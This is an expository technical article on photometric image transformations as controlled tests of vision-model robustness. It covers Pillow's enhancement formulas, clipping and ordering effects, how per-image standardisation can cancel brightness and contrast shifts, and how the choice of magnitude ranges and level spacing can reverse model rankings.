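# Photometric image transformations as controlled tests of vision-model robustness

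## What photometric transformations are and how they shift the test data

A photometric transformation is a change to the pixel values of an image that leaves everything in the picture where it was. Dimming a photograph is photometric, and so is draining its colour or giving it a red tint. Rotating it is not, because that moves things. Researchers in computer vision apply these transformations to test images to find out how robust a vision model is, that is, how well it keeps giving right answers when its input changes in ways that ought not to matter. (A vision model here is a program, nowadays nearly always a neural network, that takes in an image and returns an answer such as the label "dog".)

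Photometric transformations are attractive as tests because their strength can be controlled. Nearly every transformation has a magnitude, a number that sets how strongly it acts, and a tester can set that number exactly, for example by changing a contrast factor from 0.6 to 0.58. Testers can't adjust natural conditions such as fog this precisely. The drawback is that the changes are artificial. A model that copes with a contrast factor of 0.6 may still fail on a photograph from an unfamiliar camera, and it is not obvious how far success on transformed images carries over to such photographs.

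### Pixels, labels and a shift of known form

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In the usual format, each pixel holds three whole numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Each number is stored in eight bits, so it can take 256 values, from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). So (255, 0, 0) is pure red, (0, 0, 0) is black, and three equal numbers make a grey. All the red values together form the red channel. *Pillow (PIL Fork)* (Lundh and Clark, 2026), the manual for a widely used Python image library, describes this format. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a photometric transformation is a rule for changing these numbers without rearranging them.

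A vision model is usually trained on one sample of images and tested on another from the same source. A distribution shift occurs when the model later receives images from a different source, such as another camera, another country or a darker season. Accuracy tends to drop, and Volpi and Murino (2019) point out in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* that this happens even when the two sources look very similar.

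Shifts of this kind are awkward to study. Many things change at once, nobody can say by how much, and somebody has to label the new pictures by hand. Applying one fixed transformation to every image in an existing test set gets round all of this. Write $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the test images, $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for their labels, $M$ for the model and $T$ for a transformation with its magnitude already chosen. The model's accuracy under the shift is

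$$A(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{M(T(x_i)) = y_i\},$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the model gets the transformed image right and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the same quantity with no transformation. The pictures are the same in both cases and so are the labels, which means that any gap between the two figures comes from $T$. A tester can also go through the set picture by picture and see which ones flipped from right to wrong.

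Volpi and Murino applied the same $T$ to all the images because they wanted to know which shifts hurt a model in general. Searching for the worst transformation of each image separately, as some earlier work did with hue shifts, would only have identified weak spots for individual images.

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software without new labels. The tester does not need to know the right output, only that two outputs should agree. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) apply it to systems that search a collection for pictures resembling a given one. Dimming a photograph of a truck does not change its subject, so the system should find trucks for both versions, and they count any other result as a fault.

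These tests are valid only if the transformation $T$ is content-preserving, meaning that a person would give the image the same label before and after it. A dimmed truck, for example, must still look like a truck. Volpi and Murino write this condition as $\mathcal{O}(T(x_i)) = \mathcal{O}(x_i)$ for every image $x_i$, where the oracle $\mathcal{O}$ is an imagined labeller who is always right. De Silva and colleagues point out that if the condition fails, we can't conclude anything about the model from a wrong answer. They add that a transformation too weak to change anything gives only trivial tests.

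In practice, researchers mostly rely on judgement to satisfy the condition. Volpi and Murino concede that their formulation does not enforce it, and they rely on simple colour operations and short sequences. Sequence length matters because mild changes compound. For example, applying a brightness factor of 0.6 three times reduces pixel values to about a fifth (0.216) of the originals. Whether a transformation meets the condition also depends on the labels. Turning images grey is harmless for reading handwritten digits but ruins a test of telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

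A synthetic shift changes the test data by altering existing images, while a natural shift comes from collecting different images and leaving them unaltered. The next few pages cover only synthetic shifts.

### The formulas

Brightness, contrast and colour look like three separate knobs, but Pillow computes them in the same way. For each one it builds what Pillow's *Source code for PIL.ImageEnhance* calls a "degenerate" image, a version with the property in question taken out entirely, and mixes it with the original. If $v$ is one channel value of one pixel, $d$ the value at the same place in the degenerate image and $f$ the magnitude, the new value is

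$$v' = f\,v + (1-f)\,d.$$

MMCV, another open-source vision library, gives the same formula in the documentation for its brightness function. A factor of 1 returns the original and a factor of 0 returns the degenerate image. Factors above 1 extrapolate past the original, away from the degenerate image. Pillow's *ImageEnhance Module* likewise describes lower factors as giving less of the property and higher factors as giving more.

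For brightness the degenerate image is black, so $d = 0$ and the formula shrinks to $v' = f v$. For colour, which photographers would call saturation, it is the picture's own greyscale version. Pillow computes the grey value of a pixel as

$$L = 0.299\,R + 0.587\,G + 0.114\,B,$$

with most weight on green. A pixel of (200, 100, 50) has a grey value of about 124, and a colour factor of 0.6 moves it to roughly (170, 110, 80). Because the three weights add up to 1, the operation leaves $L$ itself alone (rounding and clipping aside): the picture gets less colourful without getting lighter or darker. Greyscale conversion is the end of that road, a colour factor of 0, and has no magnitude of its own. Volpi and Murino, in *Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, the supplement to their paper, copy the grey value into all three channels so that the model still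 receives an image in the format it expects.

For contrast, the degenerate image is a uniform grey. Pillow converts the picture to greyscale, rounds the mean of all its pixels to a whole number $m$, and uses $m$ for $d$, so that $v' = m + f(v - m)$. Values move towards $m$ when $f$ is below 1 and away from it when $f$ is above 1.

Autocontrast and solarisation work differently. Pillow's *ImageOps Module* describes autocontrast as a remapping that makes the darkest pixel black and the lightest white. In the code, Pillow's *ImageOps.py*, this happens for each channel separately. If the lowest value in the channel is $lo$ and the highest $hi$, then

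$$v' = \frac{255\,(v - lo)}{hi - lo},$$

with any fraction cut off. In a channel that runs from 40 to 200, a value of 100 comes to 95.6 and ends up as 95. The magnitude is a cutoff, the percentage of pixels that the function ignores at each end before it looks for $lo$ and $hi$. It really is a percentage, so a cutoff of 0.3 means three pixels in a thousand. Since each channel gets its own stretch, autocontrast can also change the tint: a photograph taken in yellowish light, with little blue in it, gets its blue channel pulled up to full range. An option to preserve tone avoids this by using one greyscale histogram for all three channels.

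Solarisation leaves pixel values below a threshold $t$ unchanged and replaces every other value $v$ with its negative, $255 - v$. According to the documentation, the function inverts values "above" the threshold, but the code also inverts values equal to it. With $t = 128$, no value in the result exceeds 127, and pixels that started at 100 and 155 both end up at 100. A lower threshold brings the image closer to a complete photographic negative, so a smaller $t$ means a stronger effect.

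The last and simplest operation adds a constant $c$ to one channel of every pixel, for instance $R' = R + c$. Volpi and Murino call it a channel enhancer, though $c$ may be negative.

| Operation | New value | Setting that changes nothing | What one needs to know to compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | $f v$ | $f = 1$ | the value itself |
| Solarisation | $v$ if $v < t$, otherwise $255 - v$ | $t = 256$ | the value itself |
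| Channel addition | $v + c$, in one channel | $c = 0$ | the value itself |
| Greyscale | $L$ in all three channels | none | the pixel's three values |
| Colour | $L + f(v - L)$ | $f = 1$ | the pixel's three values |
| Contrast | $m + f(v - m)$ | $f = 1$ | the value and the image's mean grey |
| Autocontrast | $255(v - lo)/(hi - lo)$ | none | the value and the channel's histogram |
| Sharpness | $s + f(v - s)$, where $s$ is a smoothed value | $f = 1$ | the value and its neighbours |

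### What counts as per-pixel

Brightness, solarisation and channel addition change each pixel value independently of all others, so each transformation can be written as a fixed table of results for the 256 possible values and applied to any image. Colour and greyscale transformations need all three values of a pixel but nothing outside it.

Contrast and autocontrast apply the same rule to every test image, as the method requires, but the rule uses a statistic of the whole image, so its effect on a given pixel value varies between images. With a contrast factor of 0.6, a value of 200 becomes 160 in an image with a mean grey of 100, but 192 in an image with a mean grey of 180. The effect is stronger with autocontrast. A cutoff of zero leaves a photograph unchanged if each channel already runs from 0 to 255, but changes a foggy one a great deal, so the shift falls mostly on one part of the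 test set. No setting guarantees that autocontrast will leave every image unchanged, so a sweep over its cutoff (a series of tests that varies one magnitude and holds everything else fixed) does not start from the clean images.

*ImageEnhance.Contrast*, a thread on a Python mailing list, records a user's discovery of an error in how the contrast code calculated the mean. Fredrik Lundh, who wrote the original library, replied that the code dated from 1996 and put a fix into version 1.1.7. The change log in Pillow's source code dates the fix to June 2009. A contrast factor of 0.6 therefore produces a different transformation in versions without the fix. Hardly anyone runs software that old today, but such changes are a good reason to report the library version along with the magnitude.

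Sharpness often appears in the same list, and Volpi and Murino include it. It uses the same mixing formula and leaves objects where they are, but its degenerate image is a smoothed copy of the picture, in which each pixel is blended with its neighbours. Sharpness is therefore a neighbourhood filter, and its effect on a pixel depends on the surrounding values. A pixel of 200 stays at 200 whatever the factor if it is in the middle of an even patch of 200s, but it can change if it is on the edge of a dark object. Sharpness acts on edges and texture, while the other operations act on tone and colour, and a model may well cope with one kind of change but not the other. De Silva and colleagues sorted 50 ways of altering or generating images into ten categories, and they separate filtering from photometric adjustments. That seems the better practice, or at least anyone who averages results over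 a mixed list should say that it includes sharpness.

### Clipping, rounding and order

The formulas above can produce values that the 8-bit format cannot store, such as 320 or 95.6. Pillow usually clips values outside the range, setting anything above 255 to 255 and anything below 0 to 0. Fractions must also be rounded or truncated.

Clipping makes the order of operations matter a good deal. Suppose a pixel has a red value of 200, and a tester wants to add 120 to the red channel and apply a brightness factor of 0.6.

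- Addition first: 200 + 120 = 320, which clips to 255, and 255 × 0.6 = 153.
- Brightness first: 200 × 0.6 = 120, and 120 + 120 = 240.

The same two operations with the same magnitudes give 153 if the addition comes first and 240 if the multiplication comes first. Multiplying after adding also shrinks the added amount, so adding first would give 192 even without clipping, and clipping lowers that by another 39 to 153.

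Clipping also destroys information, unlike the plain difference in brightness. In the first order, all 121 red values from 135 to 255 hit the ceiling and come out as 153, and no later step can recover the differences between them. In the second order, only starting values above 225 are clipped. A sequence of transformations (a transformation tuple, in the literature) must therefore have a specified order, and swapping two entries makes a new tuple.

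The result also depends on software choices that a written formula may not show. Lundh and Clark document a second form of addition besides the clipping one, in which sums above the maximum wrap round to the bottom of the range. By the formula they print for it, 320 becomes 65, which turns a bright red into a dark one. A pipeline that first converts pixels to decimal numbers and clips only at the end would give the 192 from above. "Add 120 to red, then darken by 0.6" can thus mean at least three different tests, so anyone repeating an experiment needs the code or a very careful description.

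### How standardisation can cancel the test

Before an image reaches a network, the software usually rescales its numbers. One common way of doing so is to standardise each image: subtract the mean of its own values and divide by their standard deviation. Call the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. The network then receives

$$z_i = \frac{v_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Now change the image by any positive linear rule, $v'_i = a v_i + b$ with $a > 0$. Brightness is such a rule, with $a = f$ and $b = 0$. So is contrast, with $a = f$ and $b = (1-f)m$, since $m$ is one number for the whole picture. The new mean is $a\mu + b$. The new standard deviation is $a\sigma$, because adding a constant does not spread values out and multiplying by $a$ spreads them by $a$. The network therefore receives

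$$z'_i = \frac{(a v_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{a(v_i - \mu)}{a\sigma} = z_i.$$

Standardising an image by its own mean and standard deviation can undo a change in contrast. For example, four grey pixels with values 50, 100, 150 and 200 have a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of about 55.9, so they standardise to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A contrast factor of 0.6 turns the original pixels into 80, 110, 140 and 170, which look clearly flatter, but standardising them gives the same four values.

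A model with this preprocessing step will therefore have constant accuracy over a moderate range of brightness and contrast. This would be true even if its weights were random, though its accuracy would then be at chance level. If a second model lacks the step and its accuracy falls, the difference reflects preprocessing and may reflect nothing about what either network learned. The result can still be useful to someone who deploys the whole pipeline, but it is wrong to credit the training for it.

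Standardisation no longer fully cancels a brightness change once pixel values clip. A brightness factor of 1.4 takes the four pixels to 70, 140, 210 and 280, the last of which clips to 255, and the standardised values become −1.41, −0.41, 0.59 and 1.23. At low contrast factors, rounding loses information. A factor of 0.1 reduces the 256 possible values to about 26, and standardisation enlarges the remaining steps tenfold without restoring the shades between them. At a factor of 0, the standard deviation is zero and the formula fails. The accuracy of a standardising model therefore tends to stay level and then drop, at a point that depends on how much of the original image was near the limits.

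Which operations cancel depends on how the software standardises. If it standardises each channel separately, adding a constant to the red channel also cancels, and so does autocontrast with a cutoff of zero, up to truncation. Neither cancels if the software uses one mean and one standard deviation for all three channels. Under both methods, colour changes do not cancel because they mix the channels, and solarisation does not cancel because it inverts part of the range and leaves the rest unchanged. A complete negative has $a = -1$, so the derivation gives $z'_i = -z_i$, which reverses every sign and is a large change to the input.

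Many pipelines do something that sounds similar and has no such effect. They subtract a fixed mean and divide by a fixed deviation, both computed once from the training set. With those constants, $\mu_D$ and $\sigma_D$, the transformed image arrives as

$$z'_i = a z_i + \frac{(a-1)\mu_D + b}{\sigma_D},$$

so the shift goes straight through to the network. Papers tend to call both procedures "normalisation", and a reader who wants to interpret a brightness curve has to find out which one the word refers to.

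### What a sweep can measure

After settling the transformation, its implementation and the preprocessing, the tester chooses a range of magnitudes and the steps within it, then runs a sweep to get a curve of accuracy against magnitude. The tester might want three things from this curve.

For a particular test set and implementation, the curve of accuracy against magnitude and the record of individual answers show how fast accuracy falls as the magnitude moves away from the setting that changes nothing. Two models with the same clean accuracy can differ a good deal in this respect, and a test at one magnitude would not show whether accuracy declines gradually or drops sharply just beyond it. The curve and the record also show the magnitude at which accuracy drops below the tester's acceptable minimum, whether that happens sooner when images are darkened than when they are brightened, and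 which classes fail first.

The third question is whether the slope or the point of failure predicts anything about new photographs, and more sweeps can't answer it. A brightness factor changes the values in an image file, not the light in the room. Imatest, a company that makes software for measuring image quality, distinguishes luminance, a weighted sum of linear colour values, from luma, the same kind of sum over gamma-encoded values, which a camera has adjusted along a curve before storing them. Ordinary image files contain gamma-encoded values. Under the common approximation that light is proportional to the stored value raised to the power 2.2, a brightness factor of 0.6 corresponds to about a third of the light. In a room with a third of the light, a camera on automatic would probably lengthen its exposure or raise its gain, so the photograph might be as bright as before but have more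 blur or noise.

To test this prediction, researchers also need to run the same models on a natural shift, which consists of new images labelled by people. A model that scores well on both the transformed and the new images could just be more accurate in general, so researchers also measure effective robustness, which is accuracy under a shift beyond what would be expected from the model's clean accuracy.

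## How magnitude ranges and steps are chosen

To run a sweep, a tester must choose the lowest and highest magnitudes and the number of levels, which are the specific magnitudes to test. A test that combines transformations also needs a list of operations and a limit on how many can be applied in sequence. The transformation formulas don't determine these choices, and different groups have made quite different ones. Average accuracy depends on the range of magnitudes tested, so changing the range can change which of two models scores higher.

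### The transformation set of Volpi and Murino

Volpi and Murino wanted to search for combinations of transformations that hurt a model, so they had to write down a finite list of everything the search could try. The supplement to their paper gives the list:

| Operation | Range | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Autocontrast (cutoff in percent) | 0 to 0.3 | 20 |
| Brightness | 0.6 to 1.4, or 0.8 to 1.2 | 20 |
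| Colour | 0.6 to 1.4 | 20 |
| Contrast | 0.6 to 1.4 | 20 |
| Sharpness | 0.6 to 1.4 | 20 |
| Solarisation (threshold) | 0 to 20 | 20 |
| Greyscale | none | 1 |
| Addition to red, green or blue | −120 to 120, or −30 to 30 | 30 for each channel |

Where the table shows two ranges, the choice depended on the experiment. Volpi and Murino ran four experiments, on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), street scenes and faces. They used the narrower brightness range in three and the narrower channel range in one.

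Six operations have 20 levels, three have 30 and greyscale has one, which makes

$$6 \times 20 + 3 \times 30 + 1 = 211$$

choices for each step. A transformation tuple of length $N$ picks $N$ times from this list, in order and with repeats allowed, so there are $211^N$ tuples. For $N = 3$ that is 9,393,931, or about 9.4 million. For $N = 5$ it is about 418 billion, but no experiment used that space. Only the digit experiment had all 211 choices, and it stopped at triples. For CIFAR-10 and the street scenes, Volpi and Murino left out solarisation and greyscale, which leaves 190 choices. For faces they left out only solarisation, which leaves 191. The spaces of five-step tuples that they really searched therefore hold about 248 billion and 254 billion.

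The number of possible tuples depends far more on the tuple's length than on how fine the steps are. Halving the number of levels for every operation except greyscale, which has only one, shortens the list to 106 and leaves 1.2 million triples, about an eighth as many. Using two operations instead of three leaves 44,521 tuples, 1/211 as many. Testing every triple from the full list on 1,000 digits, the sample size in that search, would take 9.4 billion predictions.

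Volpi and Murino took most of their operations from earlier work on training and say that users should choose a set that suits their application. They note that trouble with certain grey tones might not matter for a street camera but might matter for a social network. Solarisation, which a photo filter can produce but an ordinary camera doesn't, makes sense in a test of software that screens uploaded pictures but makes little sense in a test of a self-driving car.

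### Where the levels fall

The table gives the ends of each range and a count, but not the spacing. A common choice is even steps with both ends included. With $K$ levels from $a$ to $b$, the levels are

$$m_k = a + k\,\frac{b-a}{K-1}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, K-1.$$

Under this rule, 20 contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4 are $0.8/19 \approx 0.042$ apart. The two nearest to 1 are 0.979 and 1.021, so no level leaves the image unchanged. The 30 channel additions are about 8.3 apart, and the two nearest to zero are −4.1 and 4.1. Evenly spaced levels skip the setting that changes nothing whenever the range is symmetric about that setting and the number of levels is even. Using 21 contrast levels would give steps of exactly 0.04 and put 1.0 in the middle. Keeping 20 levels but stopping one step short of the upper end (0.6, 0.64 and so on up to 1.36), another common convention in programming, would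 also include 1.0.

Including the identity setting in a sweep provides a useful check, because accuracy at that setting must equal clean accuracy, and any difference means there is a bug. Leaving it out matters little in a search for the worst tuple. An identity level also lets a triple of transformations represent a pair, with the third set to identity. Testing a list of levels cannot show how a model behaves throughout the interval between 0.979 and 1.021; doing so requires the methods of a later section.

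Code may not apply the levels it defines to the images, so this is worth checking. *augment.py* is a public script that implements Volpi and Murino's two search algorithms for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. It defines 20 evenly spaced levels for each, including both ends of the range. For the first three, the range is 0 to 1.5, and a brightness factor of 0 would give a black image. However, the operations ignore the level that the search picks. Each one calls a standard "jitter" function with a fixed setting of 0.5, which for brightness draws a new random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 for every image. The levels that the search returns as "worst" were therefore never applied to any image, and the images do not share a single transformation, although the method requires one.

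### Levels that give the same test

Even when the code uses the levels, 20 levels may not give 20 different tests. Images in the digit and CIFAR-10 experiments are 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels in total. For autocontrast, Pillow converts the cutoff percentage into a whole number of pixels, rounding down, so the largest cutoff in the table, 0.3%, ignores three pixels at each end of the histogram. Twenty evenly spaced cutoffs therefore give only four different operations, which ignore zero, one, two or three pixels at each end. Another image library, imgaug, draws its cutoff from 0 to 20% by default, which means ignoring up to 204 pixels at each end for an image of the same size. Two papers could therefore both report testing autocontrast but apply it at very different strengths.

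The solarisation range is odder, because its thresholds, from 0 to 20, all sit at the strong end of the scale. If these numbers are passed to Pillow unchanged, a threshold of 0 turns a white digit on black into a black digit on white. At the other 19 levels, the black background stays black, the fully white strokes turn black, and the faint grey pixels along their edges turn bright, so the digit becomes an outline of itself. These 19 outlines are nearly identical, because between the second level (about 1.05) and the last (20), the treatment changes only for pixels with values from 2 to 19.

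Because the digits are grey, changing the colour factor or converting to greyscale also has no effect unless an earlier step has added a tint. Different tuples can also produce the same shift. One addition each to red, green and blue gives the same result in any of the six possible orders, so 162,000 of the triples produce only 27,000 different shifts. This redundancy wastes some search time but does no other harm. It does mean that there are fewer different shifts than the 9.4 million tuples.

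### The number of levels as a weight

One of Volpi and Murino's search methods is simply to draw tuples at random, with the same probability for each. An operation's chance of selection is then proportional to its number of levels. Additions to a colour channel hold 90 of the 211 places, so a random triple contains at least one with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{121}{211}\right)^3 \approx 0.81.$$

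Greyscale has only one entry and appears in about 1.4% of triples. If the tester instead drew one of the ten operations first and then one of its levels, greyscale would appear in 27%.

Both schemes are defensible, but they describe different populations of shifts. Volpi and Murino mark the accuracy that fewer than one in a thousand random tuples fall below. That threshold, like any average over random tuples, would change under the second scheme. Doubling the number of brightness levels to get a smoother curve also gives brightness more weight in all such statistics, probably unintentionally.

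### Ranges grow when operations repeat

The ranges in the table apply to a single step, and repeated steps compound. Ignoring clipping and rounding, five contrast steps at the lowest setting multiply contrast by $0.6^5 \approx 0.078$, and five at the highest multiply it by $1.4^5 \approx 5.4$. At 0.078, an image that ran from black to white has about 20 shades left. Additions also accumulate, so two additions of 120 to red raise every red value that started above 15 to the maximum of 255.

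With 190 choices, random draws produce five contrast operations in a row only about once in 77,000 tuples. But a search for the tuples that most reduce accuracy will tend to find such runs, and these are the tuples for which it is hardest to argue that a person would still give the same label. The lowest accuracy that random search found for a face detector averaged 78.9% with three operations and 51.6% with five. Volpi and Murino observe that the detector tended to fail when features such as the nose had deteriorated or were no longer visible, so some of that drop may be due to the degraded images rather than the detector. Setting the range for the whole sequence would be safer, for instance by requiring the product of all contrast factors to stay between 0.6 and 1.4.

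### The shared scales of AutoAugment and RandAugment

Many of the ranges in use come from training. AutoAugment and RandAugment are recipes that transform training images at random so that a model sees more variety. To keep the number of settings manageable, they put very different operations on one numbered scale. In TensorFlow's *augmentation_transforms.py* (2018), part of the code for AutoAugment, the scale runs from 0 to 10. The factor for brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness is

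$$f = 0.18 \times \text{level} + 0.1,$$

and the solarisation threshold falls from 256 to 0:

| Level | Factor for brightness, colour, contrast, sharpness | Solarisation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 256 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 205 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 128 |
| 8 | 1.54 | 52 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0 |

A comment in the code gives the top factor as 1.8, but the formula gives 1.9. The level does not measure how strongly an operation changes the picture. At level 0, solarisation does nothing, while brightness leaves the picture nearly black. At level 5, brightness does nothing, while solarisation inverts pixel values in the upper half of the range. This is not a problem for AutoAugment, which picks levels separately for each operation, but accuracy averaged over operations at level 5 would not show robustness to any particular strength of change.

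PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.autoaugment* instead uses the level to set how far the factor is from 1, and chooses the direction at random with equal probability. The distance ranges from 0 to 0.9 inclusive, in 10 evenly spaced levels for AutoAugment and 31 for RandAugment. Level 0 means no change for both brightness and solarisation, and higher levels mean larger changes. RandAugment uses the same level for every operation, and by default it applies two operations at level 9 (counting from 0 to 30). That gives a brightness factor of 0.73 or 1.27, or a solarisation threshold of about 179. The code provides no evidence that these two changes are equally hard for a model or a person.

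The same instruction can produce different pictures in TensorFlow's and PyTorch's versions. One of PyTorch's ImageNet policies includes a colour operation at level 0. That level means a factor of 0.1 on TensorFlow's scale, which makes the picture almost grey, but a factor of 1 on PyTorch's scale, which leaves it unchanged.

In both versions the factor ranges from 0.1 to 1.9, more than twice the width of Volpi and Murino's range, and in a third recipe in the PyTorch code, TrivialAugmentWide, it ranges from 0.01 to 1.99. According to a comment in the TensorFlow code, the scale stops short of zero because "going to 0 just destroys it". Training can tolerate values near zero because one ruined image among thousands wastes only a little learning time. In a test, that image counts as an error against the model, so ranges from training code need checking before anyone reuses them for testing.

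The transformations used in a test can also overlap with those used in training. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.algorithms.utils.augmentation_primitives*, which adapts a training method called AugMix, offers a "safe" set of operations that excludes those overlapping with ImageNet-C and CIFAR10-C, two benchmarks of deliberately degraded images. A model trained on contrast changes may do well on a contrast test without doing any better on the rest of the benchmark.

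### Equal steps in the number, in the ratio or in what people see

Even steps in a factor are easy to program and hard to justify. A brightness factor of 0.5 halves every value and a factor of 2 doubles it, so the two are opposites and ought to lie equally far from 1. Logarithmic spacing does this by keeping the ratio between neighbouring levels constant:

$$f_k = a\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{k/(K-1)}.$$

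Five levels from 0.25 to 4, spaced by equal ratios, are 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Even spacing gives 0.25, 1.19, 2.13, 3.06 and 4, where only one level darkens the picture and the average mostly reflects brightened images. The range from 0.6 to 1.4 is also lopsided, though less so. The reciprocal of 0.6 is $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$, so the range extends further towards dark than towards bright.

Ratios also suit gamma, which bends the tone curve by $v' = 255\,(v/255)^\gamma$, because a gamma of 2 undoes a gamma of 0.5, apart from rounding. They suit changes in the colour of the light too, since tinted light roughly multiplies each channel by its own factor. They don't work for channel additions, whose range passes through zero, or for an autocontrast cutoff, whose range starts at zero.

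No rule about the magnitude alone can account for differences between pictures. As Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, point out, brightening a bright photograph makes the objects in it harder to see, while the same brightening makes those in a dark photograph easier to see. They therefore measure severity on the finished image. Their yardstick is visual information fidelity (VIF), a score for how much of the original's visual information survives in the altered copy. For an original $x$ and a copy $x'$, the visible change is

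$$\Delta_v(x, x') = \max(0,\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x, x')),$$

which runs from 0 for an untouched image to 1 when nothing recognisable is left.

To test a model, Shen and colleagues draw a magnitude at random, transform an image and compute $\Delta_v$. After many such draws, they group the images by $\Delta_v$, work out the accuracy in each group and fit a smooth curve $s(v)$ that never rises as the change gets bigger. The score is the area under it,

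$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_a = \int_0^1 s(v)\,dv.$$

Every degree of visible change has equal weight in the score, regardless of how many images show it. The spacing of the magnitudes therefore does not affect the score, as long as enough images fall in every part of the range.

ImageNet-C is simpler, with each type of corruption applied to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at five fixed settings. To measure how much of the scale these settings cover, Shen and colleagues divided the range of $\Delta_v$ into 40 bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. (Their percentages fit 39 bins better than 40, but this makes little difference.) For brightness, ImageNet-C covers 59% of the range and their own random draws cover all of it. For Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, ImageNet-C covers 43.6% and the random draws cover 87.2%. Random draws also leave gaps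 for shot noise, another kind of random speckle. The amount of noise grows exponentially with the parameter, so uniform draws miss the mild end and cover only 59% of the range.

Five settings numbered 1 to 5 do not necessarily form a single scale, either. If the saturation settings first drain colour and then add it, severity 3 can be milder than severity 2, and a change in accuracy between them is weak evidence of how robust the model is to stronger transformations. Such a list contains two short sweeps, one below a saturation factor of 1 and one above it, and it makes sense to plot them separately.

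### Keeping the range content-preserving

Volpi and Murino set their limits by judgement, which takes little effort, but readers can check those limits only by looking at examples. A limit on $\Delta_v$ is explicit and adapts to each picture. However, VIF can exceed 1 when a transformation raises contrast, and the formula above then records no change, even if the picture looks quite different. The score also ignores the labels, so a greyscale tomato can rate as a close copy even in a test of ripeness.

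An altered image keeps its label only if people can still recognise it, so the most convincing way to set a limit is to test people. Shen and colleagues had 7,718 participants sort altered images into categories, which gives a human performance curve to compare with the model's. A tester could use such a curve to end the range where people begin to fail. Shen and colleagues instead keep the whole range and compare the curves, because they also want to know where models do better than people. That's reasonable for a comparison with people, but their area score, taken alone, includes images that nobody could be expected to recognise.

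### How the range can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models have these accuracies, in percent, as contrast falls (the numbers are invented):

| Contrast factor | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 90 | 84 | 60 | 30 |
| Model B | 88 | 87 | 84 | 74 | 56 |

Model A averages 88.7 over the range from 0.6 to 1.0, and model B averages 86.3. Over the full range, from 0.2 to 1.0, A averages 71.2 and B 77.8. Which model ranks as more robust therefore depends on whether the tester stops at 0.6 or continues to 0.2. Weighting the levels differently can also change the ranking, even over the same range. For A to have the higher average across all five levels, each of the three mild levels would have to count nearly six times as much as each of the two strong ones. Adding enough extra levels at the mild end has the same effect.

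The range of magnitudes tested can change which of two real models ranks higher. Shen and colleagues compared two networks of the same architecture, SIN and SIN_IN_IN, on Gaussian noise. SIN had the higher accuracy on ImageNet-C, but SIN_IN_IN had the higher score over the whole range of visible change. They attribute this to ImageNet-C having almost no noisy images with $\Delta_v$ below 0.5, so its average barely reflects performance under mild noise.

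The measured size of an improvement also depends on the range. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tries many altered versions of an input image and passes on the one that looks most typical. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the method raised accuracy under contrast changes by 4.1% on average and by nearly 12% for the larger changes. For colour shifts, the gains were 9.9% and nearly 15%. Testing only strong contrast changes could have made the method's benefit look almost three times as large as the average.

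Averaging over several operations is another problem because some are harder than others at the chosen settings. One remedy is to divide a model's error rate on each corruption by a baseline model's error rate, a measure known as corruption error. This can also change the ranking. Suppose model P has error rates of 40% on contrast and 30% on brightness, and model Q has 50% and 22%. P has the lower plain average, 35% against 36%. If the baseline's error rates are 80% and 40%, P's ratios are 0.5 and 0.75, and Q's are 0.625 and 0.55. Q then has the lower mean ratio, about 0.59 against 0.625.

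A tester could also calibrate the magnitudes themselves by widening each range until a reference model loses, say, ten points of accuracy. The operations would then be equally hard, but only for that model. If the model standardised each image separately, which cancels most brightness changes, the brightness range would widen until clipping or rounding had badly damaged the images. Publishing the accuracy at every level, as well as the average, lets readers apply their own range and weights.

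## Varying one transformation at a time, with networks and with people

A sweep varies the magnitude of one transformation and holds everything else fixed. $A(m)$ is the accuracy at magnitude $m$, and $m_0$ is the magnitude that leaves the image unchanged, so $A(m_0)$ is clean accuracy.

A tester can run a network on the same picture with and without a change in contrast, which isolates a cause better than most experiments can. A doctor, by comparison, can't observe the same patient on the same day both with and without a drug. Most image classifiers are deterministic and retain nothing from one picture to the next, so if the answer differs, the contrast change must have caused it, provided that nothing else changed.

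Usually some pictures go from right to wrong and a few go the other way. If $n_-$ and $n_+$ are these two counts among $N$ pictures, then

$$A(m_0) - A(m) = \frac{n_- - n_+}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{n_- + n_+ - \frac{(n_- - n_+)^2}{N}},$$

where SE is the standard error of the loss. Suppose that out of 10,000 pictures, 600 go from right to wrong and 200 from wrong to right. Accuracy drops by 4 points, from 80% to 76% say, with a standard error of 0.28 points. With a fresh sample of 10,000 pictures for each setting, the standard error would be 0.59 points, so reusing the same pictures roughly halves the uncertainty.

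### Slope, breaking point and area

The slope between two neighbouring levels is the loss of accuracy divided by the distance between the levels. It measures how quickly accuracy falls, but over a short distance it is mostly noise. Twenty evenly spaced contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4 are only 0.042 apart, and accuracy may change by less than the standard error from one to the next, so it is safer to take the slope across several levels. Slopes for different operations aren't comparable, because their parameters, such as contrast factor and solarisation threshold, are on different scales.

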